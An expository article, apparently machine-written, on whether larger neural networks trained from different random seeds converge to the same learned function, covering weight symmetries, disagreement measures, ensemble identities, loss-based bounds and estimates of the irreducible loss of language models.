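# Larger neural networks and convergence toward the same learned function

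## Learned functions, random seeds and the capacity hypothesis

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as an image or the beginning of a sentence, and returns an output, such as a probability for each possible label or next word. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Because training starts from random weights, two networks with the same design and training data generally end up with somewhat different outputs. According to one argument, this difference should shrink as networks grow, because a larger network can come closer to the single best predictor for the data.

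### Networks, losses and training runs

The simplest useful network has one hidden layer. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by its incoming weights, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The result is the unit's activation, and the network's output is a weighted sum of activations. A common nonlinear function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Deeper networks stack such layers. The width n is the number of units per layer, and the parameter count N is the total number of weights. At fixed depth, N grows roughly as n squared.

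The learned function is the mapping from inputs to outputs that a trained network computes, whatever weights produce it. An architecture's hypothesis space is the set of all functions it can compute as its weights vary. Capacity is the size of that space, and researchers usually use width or parameter count as a proxy for it.

A loss measures how poorly a model's outputs match the data, so lower is better. Most models that output probabilities use the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. Each training step takes a small batch of examples, computes how the loss would change with each weight, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A training run repeats this step many times. The small language models in *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) were each trained for 143,000 steps.

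A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices. For image classifiers, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) lists three such choices: the starting weights, the order of the examples, and the random alterations many training programs make to each image. With all three fixed, repeated runs produce the same network. Van der Wal and colleagues trained language models with ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, varying both the starting weights and the make-up of the batches. Many software libraries also run low-level operations nondeterministically to save time, which a user can switch off but cannot control with a seed. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports a test in which one such operation changed an output by 0.003%.

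Early in a run, training amplifies even differences this small. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, treat a run's final weights as a function of its starting weights and a fixed list of random choices. They copied a partly trained network, perturbed the copy, and trained both on the same batches in the same order. Early on, changing a single weight was enough to make the two networks reach different solutions. Wider networks were more stable, but perturbations near the start of training could still make them diverge. In the 2023 image experiments, pairs of short runs that differed only by a slight change to one starting weight disagreed on 7.0–7.5% of their predictions.

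### Three senses of "the same network"

Two networks can have the same weights, the same representations or the same learned function. A representation is the vector of activations a network assigns to an input at some layer. Equal weights guarantee the other two kinds of sameness, but an equal function guarantees neither equal weights nor equal representations, and a network with two hidden units is enough to show why. Let

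f(x) = 1 × ReLU(2x) − 3 × ReLU(x − 1).

At x = 2 the activations are 4 and 1, and the output is 4 − 3 = 1. Swapping the two units, along with their incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights, changes the list from (2, 0, 1), (1, −1, −3) to (1, −1, −3), (2, 0, 1). The output stays the same at every x because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019) explains that reordering the units within a hidden layer leaves the function unchanged in networks of any depth. A layer of ten distinct units therefore has more than 3.6 million equivalent orderings. This makes distance between weights a poor guide to distance between functions. Averaging the weights of two networks that compute the same function can also produce a different function. The average of the two lists above gives an output of −5 at x = 2, although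 both originals output 1.

Swapping only relabels the activations, but rescaling can also change how similar the representations of two inputs are. Multiplying the second unit's incoming weight and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged, because scaling a ReLU's input by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor. However, the representation of x = 2 changes from (4, 1) to (4, 10), and the cosine between the vectors for x = 1 and x = 2 falls from 0.97 to 0.37.

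Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) show in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* that networks with one hidden layer can compute exactly the same function even when their patterns of similarity between inputs are nearly uncorrelated. However, networks whose outputs differ must also have different representations at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) explain in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of comparison methods.

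Two networks can match on one set of inputs and differ on another, so a claim that they learned the same function needs to specify the inputs. Theiss and colleagues trained two-unit ReLU networks on exclusive-or, a task with four input points where the right answer is 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. The runs ended in six distinct solutions that all solve the task, but they fall into two families that compute different functions over the rest of the plane. Similarly, a high agreement score may mean only that the test inputs were easy.

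### The best possible predictor

Most data contain randomness that no model can predict. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and a model must state a probability q of heads before each toss. Its expected log loss is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q). This is lowest at q = 0.7, where it equals 0.611 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). This minimum is the irreducible loss. The model that always answers 0.7 is the Bayes-optimal predictor, the function with the lowest possible expected loss on the true data distribution. A model that always answers 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.632 nats, so its excess loss, the part above the irreducible loss, is about 0.022 nats.

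A model that answers 0.79 has almost the same excess loss. The two would score about the same on a leaderboard, even though their predictions differ by 19 percentage points on every toss. Models with equal loss can therefore compute different functions, unless that loss is the minimum.

The same idea applies to each real input separately. For every possible beginning of a text, the Bayes-optimal next-word predictor gives the true probability of each possible next word. Nobody can write that function down, so researchers estimate the irreducible loss indirectly, from how measured losses level off as models and datasets grow.

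### Measuring disagreement

Disagreement is the average difference between two models' outputs on the same inputs. For example, if one model gives an event a probability of 0.7 and another gives it 0.6, their outputs differ by 0.1 on that input. The literature uses several measures of disagreement.

The squared difference is (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01. It suits numerical outputs and connects directly to the statistical notion of variance.

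The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares whole probability distributions. For an event that either happens or does not, with probability p under one distribution and q under the other, it equals p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). This gives 0.0216 nats for p = 0.7 and q = 0.6. Swapping the two values gives 0.0226, so the order matters. The divergence is zero only when the distributions are equal. Under log loss, a model's excess loss is the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model's, so the model that answered 0.6 for the coin has an excess loss of 0.0216 nats.

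Label disagreement measures only whether the models' top choices differ. Both models here give the event a probability above 0.5, so the score is 0. The average score over many inputs is the share of inputs on which the top choices differ.

The three can rank the same pairs of predictions in quite different orders:

| Two predictions for one event | Squared difference | KL divergence, first to second (nats) | Label disagreement |
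|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.022 | 0 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.0004 | 0.0008 | 1 |
| 0.01 and 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.036 | 0 |

Label disagreement counts a trivial difference in probability near 50% as a full disagreement and misses everything else in the table. KL divergence is the measure most sensitive to rare events, to which one model may give a hundred times the probability that another does. That sensitivity matters for language because most words are rare in most contexts. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) therefore measures disagreement between models trained from different seeds as the expected KL divergence per token, where a token is a word or a piece of one.

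Label disagreement is also hard to compare across model sizes because its maximum depends on the error rate. Two models that each err on 20% of inputs can disagree on as many as 40% of them, while two that each err on 5% can disagree on at most 10%. Larger models usually make fewer errors, so their maximum disagreement is lower whether or not their learned functions are converging in any other way. Klabunde and colleagues describe corrections that divide by the error rate or subtract the agreement expected by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the chance level. On multiple-choice questions, van der Wal and colleagues found a kappa of only about 0.5 between fully trained language models that differed in seed.

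### What the capacity hypothesis says

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the best-known version of the argument about size in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of the world. They suggest three pressures toward convergence: model capacity, the breadth of tasks a model must solve, and deep networks' bias toward simple solutions. They state the capacity hypothesis as "Bigger models are more likely to converge to a shared representation than smaller models."

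The capacity hypothesis of Huh and colleagues assumes that a globally optimal representation exists for standard training objectives. They argue that, with sufficient data, a larger hypothesis space and better optimisation should together yield better approximations to that optimum. Networks with the same objective, or with objectives that have similar minimisers, should then approach the same point even if their architectures differ. Their illustration shows hypothesis spaces as regions in a space of functions. Two small regions may both miss the optimum, and training then settles on a different point in each. Two large regions are more likely to cover the optimum, so both runs can end there.

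The picture shows functions, but the conclusion drawn from it is about representations. This difference matters little for some networks, such as contrastive encoders, which learn to tell observations that occur together from random pairs and output the representation itself. For one idealised family of these encoders, Huh and colleagues derive that the minimum of the loss fixes the inner products between representations, up to a constant. The difference matters more for classifiers and language models, because their loss depends only on the final output. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that networks with the same mapping on the training data may still have different internals, and they use the simplicity bias to argue that the internals should converge too.

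*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can judge the platonic hypothesis true or false without first defining "shared" by stating which transformations of a representation count as leaving it the same. In practice, how much convergence is found also depends on the similarity score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) attributes much of the reported convergence in global similarity to the width and depth of the networks compared, but finds that agreement about nearest neighbours remains after correcting for this.

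### Four claims inside the argument

**Large networks contain the optimum.** At fixed depth, a wider network can compute everything a narrower one can, because the extra units can have outgoing weights of zero. The best function available therefore never gets worse with width. Whether it becomes optimal is less clear. DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) divides a language model's expected loss into the irreducible loss, a gap due to the limited hypothesis space, and a gap due to limited data and training. The fitted formula is

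loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where D is the number of training tokens. The term in N shrinks steadily but is never zero at any finite size, so "comes close to the optimum" is the most this fit supports.

The capacity hypothesis also depends on training, because a hypothesis space can contain an excellent function that no run ever finds. For DeepMind's Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a hypothesis-space gap of about 0.08 nats per token and a data-and-training gap of about 0.16. Ten times as many parameters on the same data would cut the first gap to roughly 0.04 and leave the second unchanged. In this fit, then, the argument depends more on sufficient data than on capacity. Low disagreement between runs is not by itself evidence of a nearly optimal model, because training could lead them all to the same mistakes.

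Under log loss, the optimum is unique on inputs that occur in the data distribution, because excess loss is an average KL divergence, which is zero only if the model matches the true distribution. Fehlauer and colleagues likewise observe that language models would all coincide if they could fit the data-generating distribution perfectly. The optimum is not unique under a loss that counts only wrong labels. For the 70% coin, every predicted probability above 0.5 is then equally good. Nor is it unique on inputs outside the data distribution, which don't affect the expected loss. If the hypothesis space is too small to contain the true optimum, the best function within it need not be unique either.

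Two networks can compute the same function with different internals, as the rescaled two-unit network shows. Training may still tend to pick similar internals from the many that would work. Theiss and colleagues find that when the function is held fixed, the range of possible similarity scores widens with width, up to a limit. If function were the only constraint, that range would have to narrow for the capacity hypothesis to hold. They also prove that, under certain conditions, choosing the weights with the smallest sum of squares leaves a single pattern of similarities at every sufficient width. Common training methods penalise large weights, but this does not guarantee that a run ends at the minimum.

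## Why a larger hypothesis space should bring models together

Let R(m) be the lowest expected loss that any network with m hidden units can reach. A larger network can represent every function that a smaller one can, so R(m) never rises as m grows. It also cannot fall below the irreducible loss, so it must eventually level off.

A larger hypothesis space does not by itself ensure that a network can learn the Bayes-optimal predictor. A classical theorem addresses part of this problem by showing that a network with enough ReLU units in one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. But the network may need an enormous number of units, and the theorem does not cover training.

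The last step is that networks close to the optimum must be close to one another. That follows only if the optimum is unique.

### When the optimum is unique

Under squared loss, the best prediction for an input is the average outcome for that input, as Wood, Mu and colleagues explain in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023). Call this function f*. The expected loss of any function f is then

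loss of f = irreducible loss + average of (f(x) − f*(x))².

The second term is zero only when f matches f*. It also limits how far apart two good models can be. If each has an excess loss of at most e, each lies within √e of f*, so they lie within 2√e of each other, and their disagreement, which is the square of that distance, is at most 4e. Log loss also has a unique optimum.

A restricted hypothesis space can have more than one optimum. Suppose the target is x₁ + x₂, where the two features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. If a model can use only one feature, predicting x₁ and predicting x₂ are equally good. Each misses the other feature, so each has an expected squared error of 1. Two training runs could both find an optimum and still make unrelated predictions, with an average squared difference, (x₁ − x₂)², of 2. If the model can use both features, the only optimum is x₁ +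 x₂, which has an error of 0, and any two runs that reach it agree exactly.

Even then, models need to agree only on inputs the data cover. If x₁ and x₂ were always equal in the data, the functions x₁ + x₂, 2x₁ and 2x₂ would all have zero error, but at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 they give 1, 2 and 0. Expected loss also only loosely constrains what models do on rare inputs. Two models that differ by 1 on one input in a million, and match elsewhere, disagree by only 0.000001 on average. Huh and colleagues expect broader data and more tasks to help, because each new example or task adds a constraint, and fewer solutions satisfy all of them.

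When the training set is finite, a larger hypothesis space can contain more functions that fit it. Suppose the model is ax₁ + bx₂ and the only training example is x₁ = x₂ = 1, with target 2. If the model can use only one feature, only 2x₁ and 2x₂ fit. If it can use both, every pair of weights with a + b = 2 fits. Gradient descent changes a and b by equal amounts on this example, so the difference between them stays the same throughout training. Two runs with different seeds therefore learn different functions, even though the larger space contains the right answer and both runs reach zero training loss. A second example with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and target 1 would leave only a = b = 1. Huh and colleagues rely on the simplicity bias to counter the problem of many functions fitting the same data.

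### The midpoint identity

The argument so far applies only to models close to the best possible function. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (Eaton, Goel and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by comparing two models with their own average.

Take two models f₁ and f₂ and a target y, and write r₁ = f₁ − y and r₂ = f₂ − y for their errors on one example. The midpoint model, which predicts (f₁ + f₂)/2, has error (r₁ + r₂)/2. For any two numbers,

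(r₁ − r₂)² = 2r₁² + 2r₂² − (r₁ + r₂)².

The left side is the squared difference between the two predictions, because y cancels. The last term is four times the midpoint's squared error. Averaging over the data gives

D = 2 MSE(f₁) + 2 MSE(f₂) − 4 MSE(midpoint),

where D is the disagreement and MSE is the expected squared error. In the two-feature example, the midpoint of the one-feature models predicts (x₁ + x₂)/2. It misses the target by that same amount, so its error is 0.5. The formula gives D = 2 + 2 − 2 = 2, which matches the direct calculation.

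The midpoint's loss is lower than the two models' average loss by exactly D/4. Krogh and Vedelsby proved in 1994 that, for any number of models, the loss of the averaged prediction equals the members' average loss minus their average squared distance from that prediction. Researchers usually use this identity to explain why ensembles work. Eaton and colleagues use it to infer that if averaging two models could not have reduced the loss much, the models must already make similar predictions.

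### From the learning curve to a bound on disagreement

How much averaging can help depends on what a larger network could do. Place two networks with m hidden units side by side, feed both the same input, and halve their output weights. The result is a single network with 2m hidden units that computes the midpoint, so the midpoint's error is at least R(2m). If f₁ and f₂ each have an error of at most R(m) + ε, the identity gives

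D ≤ 4(R(m) − R(2m) + ε).

Here ε is the amount by which each network may fall short of the best network of its size. In the two-feature example, R is 1 with one feature and 0 with two. With ε = 0, the bound is therefore 4, while the actual disagreement is 2. The bound is loose because the midpoint is not the best two-feature model. The proof holds however the two networks came to differ, whether through different seeds, training samples or wiring.

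The bound depends on how much doubling a model's size would lower the error, not on how high the error is. Suppose the target is the product of three independent features, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Knowing one or two of the features gives no information about the product, so the best prediction is 0 whether a model may use one feature or two. The error is 1 in both cases, which is no better than predicting without any features. The bound for optimal one-feature models is therefore 4(1 − 1) = 0, and they do all predict 0. Random noise in the target doesn't change the bound either, because it adds the same amount to R(m) and R(2m).

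The bound therefore need not fall steadily with size. A learning curve can stay flat for a long time and then drop sharply, and the bound rises near the drop. Without further assumptions, Eaton and colleagues can guarantee only that a flat stretch exists. If the best error starts at 1 or less, it can fall by 0.01 at most 100 times, so some doubling must lower it by 0.01 or less. In the worst case, the first such doubling comes at 2¹⁰⁰ hidden units, or about 10³⁰.

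Measured learning curves are usually much smoother. Eaton and colleagues cite studies in which the loss approaches its limit as a power law, with the remaining excess proportional to m^−γ and γ typically between 0.05 and 0.5. Doubling m then removes a fraction 1 − 2^−γ of the excess, so the bound shrinks at the same rate as the excess. With γ = 0.1 and a negligible ε, the bound is about 0.27 times the excess, far tighter than the factor of 4 from the uniqueness argument. But progress is slow, since halving the bound takes 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times the size. With γ = 0.5 it takes only four times the size, and with γ = 0.05 about a million times.

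Some model families do not need the doubling. Gradient boosting, for example, builds a weighted sum of many small models, and the average of two such sums is another sum of the same kind. Both runs therefore approach the best predictor in the same family. Eaton and colleagues prove that their disagreement after k rounds falls at least as fast as 1/k, provided each round finds a nearly optimal addition. Representing the average of two neural networks of a given size usually takes a larger network, so the bound for networks compares two sizes.

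### The counterpart for log loss

Eaton and colleagues extend their bound only to other losses whose curvature stays above some positive minimum. Log loss fails this condition when the outputs are logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities, because it flattens out as a correct prediction becomes more confident. An exact identity still exists if the models are combined by averaging their log-probabilities and then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. Wood and colleagues note that this is equivalent to averaging the networks' logits.

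For two predictions q₁ and q₂, the pooled prediction gives outcome y the probability √(q₁(y)q₂(y))/Z, where Z is the sum of those square roots over all outcomes. Taking minus the logarithm gives

loss of the pool = average loss of q₁ and q₂ + ln Z.

Z is at most 1, so pooling lowers the loss by −ln Z, whichever outcome occurs. The log-probability under the pool also exceeds the members' average log-probability by −ln Z at every outcome, and the mean of that difference is the mean KL divergence from the pool to the members. Therefore

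average loss of the members − loss of the pool = mean KL divergence from the pool to the members.

For example, if one model gives an event a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5, the pool gives it 0.75. If the event happens, the members' average loss is 0.399 nats and the pool's is 0.288. If it does not, the losses are 1.498 and 1.386. The gain is 0.112 nats in both cases, which is also the mean KL divergence. Averaging the probabilities directly would give 0.7, for a gain of 0.043 nats if the event happened and 0.294 if it did not.

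*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) splits a language model's excess loss into two parts. One is this gain, the spread, which pooling removes. The other is the excess loss of the pool, which includes the errors that all the members share.

Wood and colleagues measured the same quantity for small image classifiers, each trained on a different resample of a set of handwritten digits. Networks with 20 hidden units disagreed with each other significantly more than networks with 100 did. The ensemble of larger networks still had the lower loss because its members were individually much better.

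No comparable identity exists for the rate of wrong labels. Wood and colleagues prove that the change in error rate from ensembling depends on the true labels as well as on the predictions, however the ensemble combines its members' labels. A majority vote can have a higher error rate than the ensemble's members have on average.

The side-by-side construction also works for log loss, because a network twice the size can average two sets of logits. The pool's loss is then at least R(2m), and the spread is at most R(m) − R(2m) + ε, where R is now measured in log loss.

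### Whether training finds nearly the best network of its size

The bound cannot fall below ε's contribution, and ε includes every shortfall from limited data, imperfect optimisation and a poor choice of wiring. Wiring matters because Eaton and colleagues define R(m) as the best error over all ways of connecting m hidden units, whereas an ordinary training run adjusts the weights of one fixed wiring.

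DeepMind's fitted formula for language models gives rough values for these quantities. It measures size in parameters, which works equally well here because two networks side by side have twice as many parameters as one. For Chinchilla, doubling the parameters would lower the loss by about 0.02 nats. If we use the data-and-training gap of 0.16 nats as ε, the bound on the spread is about 0.18 nats, roughly nine-tenths of it from ε. The actual spread could be much smaller, but the learning curve does little to guarantee that here.

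Ensembles offer a direct test of the assumption. If the average of several trained networks outperforms a single trained network with the same total number of parameters, the single network cannot be the best of its size, because the average is itself a network of that size.

*Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (Chirkova, Lobacheva and Vetrov, 2020) compares a single network with an ensemble of thinner ones on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. One WideResNet-28-10, a standard image classifier, reached 80.6% accuracy, while sixteen thinner versions with the same total number of parameters reached 82.52% together. Ordinary training of the single network therefore missed a clearly more accurate function with the same number of parameters. The ensemble does have more hidden units, however. Each thin network has a sixteenth of the parameters but about a quarter of the width,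 so the sixteen together have about four times as many hidden units as the single network. *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* (2020) reports a similar advantage in log loss, including for parameter budgets smaller than that of the standard network.

Later evidence is more favourable to single networks. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) finds that ensembles of deep networks perform about as well as one larger network with the same number of parameters. It also derives a limit on how much the two can differ in random-feature models, which are networks in which only the output weights are trained.

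Among language models, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that one larger model usually had a lower loss than a pair or triple of smaller ones with the same total number of parameters. For the pairs, this makes it unnecessary to assume that the larger model was nearly optimal, though it does not prove that it was. If a trained model with twice the parameters has a lower loss than two smaller ones pooled, their spread must be less than the measured drop in loss between the two sizes.

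The larger model's advantage may not last, since it generally shrank as the models grew. In the curves Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted, the spread falls more slowly with size than the loss does, so at some size the pair should outperform the larger model. If this prediction is right, trained language models of that size will fall measurably short of the best their parameters allow, and they will disagree more than the learning curve alone would permit.

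### Using disagreement to improve a model

When two models have the same squared loss but make different predictions, the average of their predictions has a lower loss than either model. In *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023) also use data to find which model is wrong, and on which inputs.

Suppose two models predict the probability of an event, and their predictions differ by more than δ on a share α of inputs. Those inputs fall into two groups, depending on which model gives the higher probability. One of the groups contains at least α/2 of all inputs. The models' average predictions on that group differ by more than δ, so at least one model's average differs from the event's true frequency there by at least δ/2. Shifting that model's predictions on the group to remove this difference lowers its expected squared error by at least αδ²/8. If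 the models differ by more than 0.2 on 10% of inputs, the improvement is at least 0.0005.

The two parties can repeat this until the models differ by more than δ on less than a share α of inputs. Every round lowers a squared error that cannot go below zero, so the process must end. In the case above, where both models start at a squared error of 0.2, it takes at most 1,600 rounds by Roth and colleagues' bound. The procedure needs fresh labelled data, but the amount does not depend on how complex the models are.

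The same correction works on the two one-feature models. If the features are normally distributed, the target averages 0 wherever x₁ is greater than x₂, but the prediction x₁ averages 0.56 there. Subtracting 0.56 in that region and adding 0.56 everywhere else lowers the model's error from 1 to 0.68. The corrected model compares both features, so it is outside the one-feature class. Roth and colleagues attribute many reports of equally accurate but conflicting models to researchers searching within a fixed class, which can exclude the improved model. Ordinary training doesn't compare separate runs, so the improvement may go unused.

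Roth and colleagues stress that their procedure guarantees agreement but not truth. For example, two people might forecast rain from the date alone, in a world where it rains on half of all days. No one can tell from past outcomes whether every day has a 50% chance of rain or the rainy days were picked at random in advance. If both forecasters always answer 50%, they agree perfectly and the procedure stops at once, even though anyone with a list of the picked days could predict every day correctly.

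## How loss near its minimum forces language models to agree

Two forecasters who are both nearly optimal must agree, although forecasters can also agree while both miss most of what there is to know, as in the rain example. For language models, a short calculation gives the largest possible distance between two models from how far each model's loss is above the minimum. This calculation requires only the two models' losses and the irreducible loss, which is hard to find. The learning-curve bound works even when losses are high, but it requires comparing two sizes of network.

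### Excess loss as a divergence

Let p(y|x) be the true probability that token y follows context x, and q(y|x) the probability that a model gives it. In context x, the model's expected log loss is the sum over all tokens of p(y|x) × (−ln q(y|x)). Since −ln q = −ln p + ln(p/q), this sum splits in two:

expected loss in x = Σ p(y|x) (−ln p(y|x)) + Σ p(y|x) ln(p(y|x)/q(y|x)).

The first sum is the entropy of the next token, which is the loss of a model that knew p exactly. The second is the KL divergence from p to q. Averaging over contexts gives

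loss of q = irreducible loss + average KL divergence from p to q.

Only the second term depends on the model, so a model's excess loss is its average KL divergence from the true distribution. This holds exactly for any architecture or training method.

Suppose the next word in some context is "tea", "coffee" or "water", with true probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The entropy is 1.030 nats. A model that assigns these words probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 has an expected loss of 1.055 nats, which is 0.025 more than the entropy. A second model that assigns 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 errs in the opposite direction, and its expected loss is 0.030 nats above the entropy.

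### From excess loss to disagreement

KL divergence is a poor measure for the next step because two models can each have a small divergence from p and still have a large divergence from each other. Suppose a token never occurs in some context. One model gives it a probability of 0.01 and another gives it 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and both are otherwise right. Their excess losses are 0.01 nats and practically 0, but the divergence from the first model to the second is about 2.2 nats.

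Total variation distance avoids this problem. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, and it equals the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of tokens. It runs from 0 to 1, and for the two models of the impossible token it is only 0.01. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, ties it to the KL divergence:

TV(p, q) ≤ √(KL(p‖q)/2).

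Total variation also obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two models is at most the distance from the first to p plus the distance from p to the second. The last step is to average over contexts. An average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average, so if the models have excess losses of ε₁ and ε₂,

average TV(q₁, q₂) ≤ √(ε₁/2) + √(ε₂/2).

If two models each have an excess loss of 0.02 nats, the bound is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. At 0.08 nats each, it is 0.4. At 0.5 nats each, it reaches 1, which any two models satisfy.

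The bound is fairly tight in the worst case. The two models of "tea", "coffee" and "water" are 0.2 apart, and the bound for them is 0.24. Models that err in the same direction can be much closer together than the bound requires.

The bound is proportional to the square root of the excess loss, so halving the bound requires cutting the excess loss to a quarter. According to DeepMind's 2022 scaling-law fit, that would take about 59 times as many parameters and 141 times as much data. Guaranteeing an average distance of at most 0.01 would require each model's excess loss to be no more than 0.00005 nats.

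Disagreement can also rise while the bound falls. Fehlauer and colleagues followed small language models through training and found that models with different seeds grew less alike between steps 256 and 2,000, even as their losses kept falling. Just before this, all the models had learned roughly the overall frequency of each word, which is the same for every seed. They then began to use context, at first each in a different way.

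### What the bound leaves free

An average excess loss of 0.02 nats can hide large errors on a few contexts. A model could be perfect on 99% of contexts and 2 nats off on the other 1%. If the next token in those contexts is certain, like the last digit of a sum, a model that is 2 nats off gives the right digit a probability of about 0.14. Two such models could each put the remaining 0.86 on a different wrong digit. They would then be 0.86 apart on each of those contexts, but less than 0.01 apart on average over all contexts.

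The average excess loss limits how often two models can disagree strongly. For their predictions to be more than 0.5 apart in total variation distance in a given context, their excess losses there must add up to at least 0.25 nats. If each model's excess loss averages 0.02 nats, this can happen in at most 16% of contexts.

Small differences also accumulate over a passage. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so the divergence for a whole text is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. At 0.02 nats per token, the divergence over 1,000 tokens is 20 nats, which means the true distribution gives a typical passage about 485 million times the probability that the model does. Pinsker's inequality also applies to whole passages, and for two such models the bound reaches 1 after 25 tokens. Two models could therefore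 make nearly the same next-word predictions and still tend to write quite different essays.

Like any expected loss, these averages do not constrain how models behave in contexts outside the data distribution. A model that writes at length can soon reach such contexts, because its own output becomes the context and need not resemble the data. Models also tend to disagree more in contexts that are unusual but still within the distribution. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues report that the spread can be several times higher on specialised material, such as chess games, folk tunes and chemical formulas, than on ordinary web text.

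Developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant by training it on chosen examples and then by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. This later training changes the target distribution, so a difference between the model's predictions and the original text is no longer necessarily an error. Many different outputs may also earn the same reward. For example, if the reward depends only on whether a program passes its tests, every program that passes earns the same reward.

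Pretraining loss does not measure the effects of later training, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The bound therefore applies to pretrained models, and two assistants built on nearly identical ones can still behave differently.

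### Estimating the irreducible loss

To estimate the irreducible loss, researchers train models of several sizes, fit a curve such as

loss = E + A/N^η,

and read off E, the level at which the curve would flatten out if N grew without limit. In DeepMind's 2022 fit, E is 1.69 nats per token and Chinchilla's excess loss is about 0.25 nats, so two models of its quality could be at most 0.70 apart on average.

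Ravanbakhsh and colleagues made a newer estimate of the loss floor in November 2026. They measured the losses of 77 public models and 98 small models of their own on web text collected in August 2026, which the public models were unlikely to have seen in training. Their central estimate of the floor is 0.317 nats per byte, with a range of 0.260 to 0.334. They measure loss per byte because models split text into tokens differently.

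Delphi, one of the families they tested, is a set of openly released language models. Its tokens average about 4.9 bytes on this text, so the floor is about 1.56 nats per token, with a range of 1.28 to 1.64. The 1.69 from 2022 was for different text and different tokens, so this figure does not correct it. The largest Delphi model, with 9.7 billion parameters, has a loss of 0.446 nats per byte. Its excess loss is about 0.63 nats per token, or between 0.55 and 0.92 over the range of floors. All of these values are above 0.5, so the Pinsker bound places no limit on how much two such models can differ.

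Delphi models with different seeds agree far better than the bound requires. Pooling three of the largest ones lowered the loss by 0.011 nats per byte, less than a tenth of the estimated excess loss, so the models share most of their errors. Their agreement must have some cause other than closeness to the optimum.

Larger and better-trained models will have a smaller excess, but the uncertainty in the floor affects them too. The floor's range of 0.260 to 0.334 nats per byte is about 0.36 nats per token wide. That is more than four times the 0.08 nats that would guarantee an average distance of at most 0.4, and 18 times the 0.02 nats that would guarantee at most 0.2. Even if a model were within 0.02 nats of the optimum, this method could not show it.

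The floor is uncertain mainly because the measured losses all lie well above it, where quite different curves look alike. The smallest Delphi model, with 447 million parameters, has a loss of 0.665 nats per byte. For the 1.9-billion-parameter model, a power law drawn through the smallest and largest models predicts a loss of 0.540 with a floor of 0.260, and 0.532 with a floor of 0.334. The whole range of floors, 0.074 nats wide, therefore changes the prediction by only 0.008. The measured loss is 0.531, which favours the higher floor, but only if the power law is exact. The larger Delphi models were also trained on more data, so this curve mixes the effects of model size and amount of training data.

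The form of the curve is also uncertain. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared a version in which the whole excess loss follows a power law with one in which the spread and the loss that remains after pooling follow separate power laws. Both fit the available models about equally well, but their predictions diverge at larger sizes. They call uncertainty about the irreducible loss the most important limitation of their results, though it does not affect their finding that the spread shrinks slowly with size.

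E may also differ from the true irreducible loss. It is the loss at which a particular kind of model, trained in a particular way, would stop improving, so it is too high if such models cannot learn some feature of language at any size. The true irreducible loss also depends on how much context the model may use, because earlier text can only help a perfect predictor. The public models in this test could use at most 1,024 tokens, and a predictor with access to a whole book would have a lower minimum loss.

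A model can be well calibrated even when its loss is far above the minimum. A model is calibrated if, for example, tokens it gives a 70% probability turn up 70% of the time. As Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note, a model that ignores context and always predicts each word's overall frequency is perfectly calibrated. They tried to correct the probabilities of 45 public models and lowered the loss by less than 0.34%. One of those models was the largest Delphi model, and an estimated 29% of its loss is excess above the minimum.

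### The pretraining losses published in 2026

AI companies rarely publish the pretraining losses of their best models, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), did so on November 22, 2026. The figures are log-perplexities, or average log loss per token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*), which OpenAI measured on held-out code from its own codebase. He proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

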